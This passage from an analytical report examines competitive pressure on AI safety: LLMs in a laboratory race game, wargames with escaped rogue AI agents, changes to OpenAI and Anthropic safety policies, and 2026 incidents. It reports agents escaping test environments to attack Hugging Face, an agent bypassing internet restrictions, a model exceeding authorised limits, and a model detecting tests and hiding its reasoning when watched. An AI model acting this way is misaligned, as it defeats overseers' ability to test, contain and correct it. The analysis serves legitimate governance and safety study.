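| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 made unsafe moves nearly every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its overall unsafe rate of 33 per cent implies that it was also nearly always safe when the risk was 60 per cent.

An evolutionary model of the game, in which players copy successful strategies, also predicts a switch, but at a higher level of risk. Its predicted rates of unsafe play are 99, 98 and 2 per cent for the three risk levels. People's behaviour differed greatly from these predictions, and Fernández Domingos and Han could match it only by adding a lot of random variation to the model. Theoretical results that depend on sharp thresholds may therefore describe real decision-makers poorly.

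People also varied much more than any single model. Pham and colleagues used an algorithm to group players by how they played the first five rounds, and it found eleven groups. People appeared in all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 player fell into one of two. This is probably partly because the models played against copies of themselves, so a model that opened safely always met a rival that did the same, whereas people met a variety of opponents.

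The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, but only with the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano moved unsafely 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players, although many of the theoretical models predict that extra competitors raise the danger. These races are a poor test of that prediction, because adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size.

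In these larger races, with no further instructions, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last, which seemed to support the idea that players who fall behind take more risks. When the instructions described the company's executive as keen on risk, the order reversed, to 63 per cent when leading and 50 per cent when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that this happened because players who make more unsafe moves are more likely to be in front, a problem that also affects the human data.

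Those descriptions of the executive mattered more than anything else in the study. In two-player races, switching from the most cautious of the six descriptions to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured appetite for risk made almost no difference. A company that let a language model make such decisions could therefore largely control how cautious or reckless they were through its instructions to the model.

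It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 per cent. Its share of unsafe play ranged from zero to about a third depending on the story used to present the same game. The larger models may understand the game much better, but until someone tests them, their results show only how they respond to one set of instructions, not how they would run an AI company.

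### What happens in tabletop games

Tabletop games include the negotiation, politics and surprises that the laboratory race leaves out. In Intelligence Rising, one of the longest-running, players act as states such as the United States and China and developers such as Microsoft and Baidu. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 of these games over four years. The paper reports that races were destabilising, that players often reached international agreements which then came under strain, and that cybersecurity and unexpected crises repeatedly changed the outcome.

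The fact that players raced tells us little, because the organisers designed the game to simulate a race and gave players rival roles. The agreements are more informative, because those roles did not require players to cooperate. They also suggest a limitation of the online experiment, in which players had no way to make promises. But the evidence comes from facilitators' observations, with no comparison group playing under different rules, so it can't show how often real rivals would agree or how long an agreement would last.

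RAND has published the method for its "Day After AGI" exercises more fully. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour, two-turn game in which 10 to 16 people, chosen for their careers and knowledge, play senior officials advising the US president. In this scenario, they first face a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. A week later in game time, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents caused it and are spreading through the world's computer networks.

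Across four runs, players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible once it had spread so far. They also noted that most AI experts work in the private sector and that the government would depend on network owners to learn what the agents were doing. This suggests that even a government with clear legal authority might be unable to stop an escaped system.

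The exercise shows what people with relevant experience thought was missing, including a plan for finding compromised systems and shutting them down. The organisers wrote the escape into the scenario, so the exercise can't show that such an escape is likely.

Another RAND scenario more closely resembles a race. Girven, who works on the series, says that in it, China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, while an American company claims to have AGI already and turns to the US government. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that players who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to reach it wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant cutting short the government's normal procedures.

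This fits the previous section's argument for racing, which depends on the same belief. It also shows how the belief could weaken oversight inside a government before any rival had gained an advantage. However, China's announcement came from a script, so the players were not responding to opponents who could have shown restraint in return.

Some games build in even more of the outcome. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* is a player's account of a game set in the world of *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI progress. About a dozen people took part. One played the president, another represented everyone who works on AI safety, and the writer played a rogue AI. The game therefore assumed rapid progress and a hostile system from the start. In games like this, a game master also has to decide quickly what each unexpected move achieves, so the organisers' views can affect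 the ending as well as the starting conditions.

*AGI × Animals Wargame* ran the same game once unchanged, then used a new starting scenario about animal welfare, with players representing meat producers, animal advocates, governments and AI laboratories. The game is useful for teaching and planning because its scenario is so easy to change, but that is also a reason to be careful about treating any one game's story as a forecast.

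Running the same scenario with several groups can at least show whether a reaction is peculiar to one of them. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten RAND exercises with 119 participants, although its scenario concerns AI-designed viruses, not a race. To learn whether competition itself makes players reckless, organisers would have to run the same scenario with and without a rival. They could also give only some groups a way to check whether the rival was keeping its promises.

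## What competition has done to safety practice at AI companies

AI companies compete for far more than the £2 at stake in the laboratory race. Their safety policies, release decisions and, since the summer of 2026, several pauses show how they behave. The race models suggest that a company takes only as much care as its lead allows and lowers its standards if a rival does, and leading developers have written parts of this reasoning into their rules.

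### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, High and Critical. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it added an exception. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to stay more protective than the other developer.

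Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) paraphrases it as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well", which leaves out the conditions.

Still, the condition about overall risk may restrict OpenAI less than it appears to. A second dangerous system adds less danger than the first, so OpenAI could meet the condition most easily after a rival has released one, which is when the clause applies. The promise to stay more protective than the rival is firmer, but it makes the least careful developer the reference point for everyone else.

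The duty to admit an adjustment publicly would give outsiders unusually direct evidence that a rival had changed a company's safety practice. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which placed its Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework, although the company had already announced that it was rewriting it.

### Anthropic's change of policy

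Anthropic used to make a stronger promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model's abilities were well short of a danger threshold or the required safeguards were in place. The policy's changelog describes this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

Version 3.0 dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

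Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. It changed its policy because of what it expected rivals to do, and the players in David Tan's model reason the same way.

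Anthropic kept some promises to delay, but made them depend on its competitors. The promises apply to models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
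| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their level of care, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Competitors are close behind and careless | No specific commitment |

The first row closely resembles the leader's choice in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but its condition, clear evidence that nobody will soon follow, may rarely hold. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei as saying that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which would make such evidence hard to find.

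The last row describes the situation that is most dangerous in the race models. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table doesn't cover, and it clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit (Anthropic, 2026). Freedom to pause is much weaker than a promise to pause, because competition discourages companies from pausing when they have a choice.

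The policy also lets Anthropic justify going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' systems pose similar risks anyway. If it makes this argument, it must publish a comparison with competitors and describe its efforts to obtain regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors, must both approve.

An invented example shows why this kind of argument is tempting. Suppose five companies each run an independent 10 per cent risk of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 41 per cent, and it falls to about 34 per cent if one company stops. Each company can therefore truthfully say that stopping alone would leave most of the danger in place, but if all five reason this way, none of them will stop.

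Google DeepMind had made a similar reservation a year earlier. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 described some protections as recommendations to the whole industry and said that its own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This is looser than OpenAI's clause, which OpenAI can use only after a rival has released a high-risk system and must announce if it does.

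### Did rivals cause the change?

Anthropic's own explanation is the best evidence that competition weakened a written safety commitment. But a company that wants to drop a burdensome commitment has a reason to blame its rivals, and this commitment was about to become more burdensome. Two weeks before rewriting the policy, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The old policy required new safeguards for models that crossed that threshold.

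Anthropic also had reasons unrelated to rivals or cost. It had found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models, and now prefers to ask developers to argue that their systems are safe. The change was also less abrupt than it looked, since Anthropic had already warned in earlier versions that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. It also warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they did, Anthropic's response to its fear of careless rivals would have helped make other developers less careful.

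Weakening a promise may also matter little if the original was vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analyst's commentary on the 2025 version, says that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical abilities. Such a policy is best judged by whether the company makes sacrifices because of it.

### Shorter tests and early releases

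OpenAI is the best-known case of a company accused of rushing its tests. The Decoder mentions April 2025 reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times reported that month that some testers had days instead of the months they once had, and that people familiar with the matter blamed competitive pressure.

This is useful evidence because insiders named the cause, though anonymously. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its reviews more efficient, and the framework it published that month did rely more heavily on automated testing. A shorter review can be just as careful if it finds the same faults, but automated tests cover only what someone thought to test for, and people given several months may find other dangers.

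Anthropic has relaxed its rules on timing too. In October 2024 it extended the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It also disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late, having used the extra time to improve the tests. Anthropic's explanation for the longer interval is plausible, and the delay hardly suggests haste, though competition is a possible reason for both.

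In May 2025, Anthropic changed its stricter security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released its first model under that standard. Anthropic said the dangers in question did not depend much on theft by insiders. The timing suggests that the release date influenced the decision, but Anthropic may have chosen that date for reasons other than competition.

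The most serious recent allegation is that OpenAI released its model Astra after testers told the company they could not determine whether it was safe. The allegation comes from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit. It also reports that Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Both findings make tests less informative, since a model that detects a test may behave well only during that test.

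80,000 Hours explains the release by pointing out that each week of delay gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers. This shows that OpenAI had a competitive motive, but not that this motive was decisive. By then OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards for the release, and its managers may have thought them sufficient. They may also have believed that more testing wouldn't settle the testers' doubts, in which case waiting would have gained them little.

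### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested escaped their restricted environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* says the attack lasted several days and that nobody noticed until Hugging Face raised the alarm. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all since disclosed cases in which models under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden. Some models reached the internet and entered other organisations' sites, so far without significant consequences.

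MacCarthy and Beier (2026) stress in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that these failures occurred before anyone outside the companies had access to the models. They were therefore not cases of competitive deployment, and a rule that applies only to a model's release would not have covered them.

Published explanations mostly concern engineering. MacCarthy and Beier blame inadequate development and testing procedures and, as a deeper cause, the unsolved problem of making models do only what people intend. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei partly attributed Anthropic's own, less serious incidents to a failure to filter out broken training environments. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its safety assumptions had not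 been strong enough.

None of these explanations mentions a rival, but competition could still be an underlying cause, because a company in a hurry has less time to check its training environments and its barriers to internet access. Establishing the link would require evidence that, for example, a manager skipped a check to meet a deadline set in response to a competitor's release. Incidents occurred at four competing companies, but this is weak evidence either way because those companies also use similar training methods and face the same unsolved technical problem.

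In 2026, several developers caused real but limited harm during the race. This fits Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, in which losers can also cause disasters, better than Armstrong and colleagues' original model.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI also slowed its work sharply after the July attack. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons, the attack and preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company stopped two weeks of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success) on models meant for deployment and held back its largest planned run of this kind. The article adds that much of the research on Astra and on cybersecurity stayed paused until it could meet a tougher security standard.

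Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, told reporters that teams had to pause for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes a new monitoring system that should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity.

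*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this monitoring adds about 20 per cent to computing use. The race models rarely have a real figure like this for the resources that safety precautions take. If the overhead applied to a whole training run on a fixed number of computers, a ten-week run would take twelve weeks. A developer with a three-month lead would keep most of it, but one level with a rival would fall two weeks behind.

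The August pause suggests that written policy can influence a company despite competition. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level, and the company stopped work on Astra when it thought the model might have reached that level. It did so before the leaders of the main companies had publicly endorsed pacing. But the pause came right after a public embarrassment, which would have given OpenAI a reason to act even without the framework.

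A second pause in training followed in September. Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) ties it to incidents over the summer, while Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces it to an agent that bypassed its internet restrictions on 20 September. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

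OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. This is stronger evidence of restraint than a short pause in training, since a company that shelves a nearly finished product gives up sales. But customers would notice and resent such a fault, so OpenAI might have withheld the model for commercial reasons alone.

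### Anthropic's delays

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a slowdown that did not follow a particular failure. Amodei said the company would begin the initial training of its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Anthropic would wait longer if progress on safety was not good enough by then.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to help build successors. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei described its delays as "costly".

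Anthropic is using the six weeks for security, monitoring and alignment work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to these areas and was moving more than 100 others, some of them senior. It has built restricted computing clusters to make its weights harder to steal, and says it has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Staff who had been making models more capable are now making them safer, so the delay probably slows Anthropic by more than six weeks.

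METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, recently examined Anthropic's internal data at the company's invitation. According to WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. At that rate, Anthropic would lose as much progress in a six-week delay as it would have lost in twelve weeks a year earlier.

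These pauses are strong evidence against the view that competing companies cannot slow down at all. They are easier to reconcile with the milder claim that competition limits how much a company will slow down. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would use half its lead. It would be much harder to reconcile the milder claim with a company that kept waiting after a rival overtook it, so Anthropic's January decision may be more informative than its November one.

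Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a leader slows down when it expects its rival to respond in kind, could explain the pauses differently. According to Infobae, the only step Anthropic took in September without waiting for others was to admit outside evaluators, and slowing down depended on agreements with other companies and governments. By November, Anthropic was willing to slow down for a time on its own. This might reflect greater confidence that rivals would do the same, or greater fear of the danger.

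### Competition that improves safety

Competition may also raise safety standards. Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies partly on competition for staff. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the press sometimes create similar pressure.

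In at least one visible case, an AI company has matched a rival's safety promise. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that after Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, Altman said OpenAI would do the same. People in the laboratory race, by contrast, tended to copy a rival's unsafe moves.

This kind of competition probably works best for measures that are visible and do little to slow a company down. A company can keep training its next model while evaluators work, but a long delay gives its rivals time to catch up. Zvi suspects that some candidates praise whichever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it. He thinks the effects are usually good anyway.

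Fear that others will be careless can also motivate safety work. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in August that he felt an urgent need to prepare for similar developments outside OpenAI. But the same fear can justify trying to stay ahead of competitors, so it doesn't predict whether a company will prioritize safety.

### Why the cause is hard to establish

Insiders say that rivalry discourages caution. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and described a race in which even worried developers "fear slowing down" because a competing company or country could get ahead. His account supports this, but it can't show how much testing any particular company would have done without rivals.

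Every leading AI developer has competitors, so researchers have no comparison group that would show how competition affects safety practice. Comparing a company with its own past is little better. Since GPT-4, models have become more capable and harder to test, automated testing has improved, and companies have gained far more money and staff. Any of these changes could affect how long a safety review takes.

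Most of the evidence also comes from the companies. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead for its mission, but outsiders can't easily check what it would have earned otherwise. Zvi concludes that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice. GovAI notes that even Anthropic's new risk reports rely largely on self-reporting. METR's review is a partial exception, though its estimate concerns Anthropic's speed, and a company can move fast while also taking more care.

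Restraint can also be profitable. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the six-week delay. With the company worth around $1.3 trillion, that was a gain of very roughly $200 billion. Other news may have moved the price, so a single day's trading can't show that investors welcomed the delay. But they did not punish it, despite the usual fear that public shareholders would.

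Some commentators had already read Amodei's September essay as marketing before the share sale. Alberto mentions this reading in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* but chooses to take Amodei's worries at face value. Anthropic also had strong financial reasons not to slow down. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites reports that it has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80 per cent of it under terms it cannot cancel. Spread evenly, the fixed part would cost nearly $5 billion every six weeks. The company can use some of that computing to serve customers while it delays training, but these commitments would make a long pause hard to sustain.

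Legal concerns can also both encourage caution and discourage firm safety commitments. Amodei thinks AI companies should be liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care. A company that had paused after a warning could cite the pause in its defence, while one that carried on would have more to explain. But a court or regulator can hold a firm written promise against a company that breaks it, which gives lawyers a reason to prefer flexible wording whatever rivals are doing.

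Evaluators with access to a company's internal records could find some evidence of whether competition has shortened testing. They could compare the testing time planned for each model with the time actually spent, and see whether tests became shorter after a rival announced a release. Minutes and messages from the same days might show what reasons managers gave. If tests were just as short when no rival release was near, competition would be a less likely explanation than cost or habit.

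## Why control can pass to the actor who takes the most risk

Several AI companies showed some restraint in 2026, but the average company's caution may matter less than the caution of the company that ends up with the most powerful system. A company can win the race to build that system by taking risks. A single over-optimistic actor can release a system that everyone else would hold back, and customers can leave a supplier that refuses a dangerous request for one that accepts it.

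### When risk wins the race

Suppose five equally capable developers differ in how much risk they accept. Each one's chance of causing a disaster is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and none of them reacts to what the others do. Under the scoring rule that Bova and colleagues take from the Armstrong model, a team gains speed by giving up safety, so the developer with the highest risk wins. The developers' average risk is 50 per cent, but the winner's averages 83 per cent, because the highest of *n* such numbers averages *n*/(*n* + 1). With ten developers, the winner's risk would average 91 per cent.

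In this example, the winner of the competition tends to be one of the more reckless developers, even though no developer cuts its safety work because of a rival. When the winner deploys, it has on average a five in six chance of disaster.

The figure of 83 per cent assumes that all five developers are equally capable and that recklessness never causes a developer to fail before the race ends. The table shows what happens if either assumption changes. An "early failure" is a private setback that eliminates one developer from the race.

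| Five developers | Winner's average risk |
|---|---|
| Equally capable, no early failures | 83% |
| Capability varies as much as risk | 74% |
| Capability varies five times as much as risk | 57% |
| Equally capable, early failure half as likely as disaster | 73% |
| Equally capable, early failure as likely as disaster | 50% |

In the last row, a developer with an 80 per cent risk of disaster also has an 80 per cent chance of dropping out early. The winner is then no more reckless than the average entrant (leaving out the 3 per cent of races that nobody finishes).

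In real races, early failures would probably filter out only the kinds of recklessness that customers notice. A small chance of losing control of an advanced model may cause its developer no trouble until control is actually lost.

A large lead also protects against this kind of selection, because the leader can be careful and still win. Winners in the online race experiment tended to make more unsafe moves than losers, but the experiment's rules almost guaranteed this.

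### The unilateralist's curse

A dangerous system can also reach the world when nobody is reckless or selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can carry out some action alone. Each wants to act only if it would benefit everyone, but each has to estimate the benefit and may get it wrong. If the action is harmful and each of *N* members has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it worthwhile, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

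1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

When *p* is 10 per cent, this comes to 41 per cent with five members and 65 per cent with ten. In an auction, the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth, even if the bidders are right on average. Similarly, even if developers' estimates of harm are unbiased, the developer that releases a harmful model is likely to be the one that most underestimated the harm.

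Copying makes this worse by increasing the number of actors. If 100 people or groups hold a model's weights, and each is 1 per cent likely to misjudge a harmful use, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 63 per cent.

These figures hold only if the actors make their mistakes independently. If five developers all relied on the same safety test, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of a harmful release would stay at 10 per cent. If they relied on the shared test half the time and on their own judgment otherwise, it would be about 25 per cent. Leading developers use similar training methods and hire one another's staff, so their errors probably overlap. The simple formula may therefore overstate how much danger one more company adds.

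Overlapping errors also have a disadvantage, because they make a second opinion less useful. Suppose each of five developers has a 10 per cent chance of judging a harmful release to be safe. If their errors are independent, a majority vote would approve it less than 1 per cent of the time. If they all rely on the same faulty test, the vote would approve it 10 per cent of the time, as often as any one of them would alone.

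Competition can also link the developers' decisions. One company's risky release may lead its rivals to relax their own rules, as OpenAI's competitor clause allows it to do, and the first mistake would then matter more than the formula implies.

An actor can partly correct for the curse without consulting anyone by asking what it should believe if it turned out to be the only one in favour. Bostrom and colleagues work out how much caution this calls for in an example where the typical error is as large as the typical difference in benefit between actions. A lone agent should act whenever its estimate of the benefit is above zero. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate exceeds about half the typical error, and with four, only if it exceeds the full typical error.

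This kind of caution is useful even if only some actors adopt it. If four of the five developers never released a harmful model by mistake, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 41 to 10 per cent. This is a reason to doubt the common argument that one company's restraint achieves nothing. But the calculation assumes that the fifth developer wants what is best for everyone. A developer that expects to profit from the release, or fears that a rival will release first, may go ahead even when it estimates that the release would do more harm than good.

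The paper's general remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position defer to a law, a vote or some other group decision. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The suspension held until a conference agreed on guidelines the following February. National laws are less reliable when several countries can act, because the country with the most favorable view of a technology is the most likely to allow it.

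### Has acting alone usually done good?

The main objection to this remedy is that history doesn't clearly support conformity. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that even the paper proposing the remedy concedes this. Many advances came from people who ignored their contemporaries' disapproval. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't.

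Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures. In 1859, for example, Thomas Austin had a dozen or two European rabbits brought to Australia, where they multiplied into a national pest. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that earlier societies were too deferential, in which case a bias towards acting alone would have helped to offset that deference.

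The historical objection is a convincing defence of dissent in general, and it matters for AI because a whistleblower at an AI company also acts alone. It is a much less convincing defence of releasing a dangerous system. Societies could learn from a bad theory or a failed invention and try again, so a few large successes could make up for many mistakes, but not for one that permanently ended human control.

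### When any one actor can block

The problem reverses if every actor must agree before anything happens, because any one of them can then block a useful action by mistake. For example, any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution that would have done good. The table shows both kinds of error for five actors who each independently misjudge a decision 10 per cent of the time.

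| Rule | Chance that a harmful release goes ahead | Chance that a useful release doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can release | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any one can block | 0.001% | 41% |

Letting any one actor block a release makes sense if a harmful release could be catastrophic and delaying a useful one only costs money. But this works only if nobody can get around the block, and an actor who holds the weights usually can.

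A joint pause on AI development has the opposite structure, because the pause is the useful action and any one developer can spoil it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, graded nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The *AI Safety Index* examines the calls for a possible pause that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had made by the summer. No company promised to pause first, and each call depended on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical, verifiable terms.

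If ten developers each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a worthwhile pause of this kind, the pause would fail 65 per cent of the time. Developers who expected to gain from its failure would be more likely to reject it. Anthropic's delay in November avoided this problem because it did not need other developers' consent, but this also meant that they were not bound by it.

### Replacing those who refuse

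A developer that refuses a dangerous request may only send the customer to another supplier, as could happen with the Pentagon's work after its dispute with Anthropic. Suppose each of five suppliers has a 50 per cent chance of refusing a request, independently of the others. A buyer who can ask all five will find at least one willing supplier 97 per cent of the time. If each supplier refuses 90 per cent of the time, the buyer still succeeds 41 per cent of the time. The arithmetic is the same as for the unilateralist's curse, but here a supplier may agree because it wants the money, even if it understands the danger.

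Suppliers that expect a rival to take the work they refuse may stop refusing it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. They joined xAI and Mistral, a French developer, in seeking defence partnerships. Fear of losing the work to a rival is one plausible reason. The companies may also have changed their minds about national security, or simply wanted the revenue, and we can't tell from the pattern alone which explanations are right.

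A developer that refuses a task can lose the task to a rival without losing much of its power. Losing the Pentagon contract, for example, did little to weaken Anthropic. A refusal would weaken a developer much more if it drove away a large share of the developer's customers or investors, because their money would then pay for a less careful rival's next model.

How much protection a refusal gives also depends on the size of the refusing developer's lead. If the developer is a year ahead, the buyer has to accept a worse system or wait, so the refusal gives some protection for that year.

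A similar process can happen inside companies. If the most worried employees resign and the company hires people who worry less, its staff become less cautious without anyone changing their mind. Some of the worried employees will join more careful companies, as in Amodei's account of competing for recruits, which widens the gap between careful and careless companies. In a race that rewards risk, a wider gap is dangerous even if the average level of caution stays the same, because the winner will be one of the least cautious companies.

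### Are the most capable developers the least careful?

Two of the developers at the front also received the Future of Life Institute's highest safety grades, which suggests that recklessness does not reliably win. Those two, Anthropic and OpenAI, had both made models whose release the US government restricted over the summer because of what the models could do.

| Developer | Overall score (out of 4.3) | Overall grade | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
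|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. The evidence, gathered up to 3 June 2026, came from public documents, test results and a survey of the companies. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute published only the averages, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

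The five companies that answered the survey are also the five with the highest scores. They may be more careful, but their answers also gave the experts more to credit, and willingness to answer was itself one of the indicators. Another indicator was whether a company had endorsed a public statement on superintelligence, which is more a political position than a safety practice. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, which publishes models for anyone to download and modify, says the index doesn't suit its approach.

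eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely particular models perform in use. They also don't measure how much danger each company creates. A company with a C+ and an extremely capable model could be more dangerous than one with an F and a weak model. The evidence closed about five weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the second-highest score didn't prevent one of the year's worst incidents.

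Even with these limits, the grades are fairly good evidence against the claim that the least careful developer gets ahead. They are weaker evidence that care helps a developer win, because leading companies have more money for safety teams and can more easily accept delays. If a developer can be careful only because it leads, it may stop being careful once a rival catches up. The low scores further down the table are also worrying if a developer that is behind gambles or steals a leading model.

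The whole field can also become less careful while the ranking stays much the same. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta hold the top four places, and all four have weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system eroding before governments have put anything durable in its place. So far, competition seems to have lowered the leaders' standards more clearly than it has put the most reckless company in front.

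### Can careful actors copy aggressive ones?

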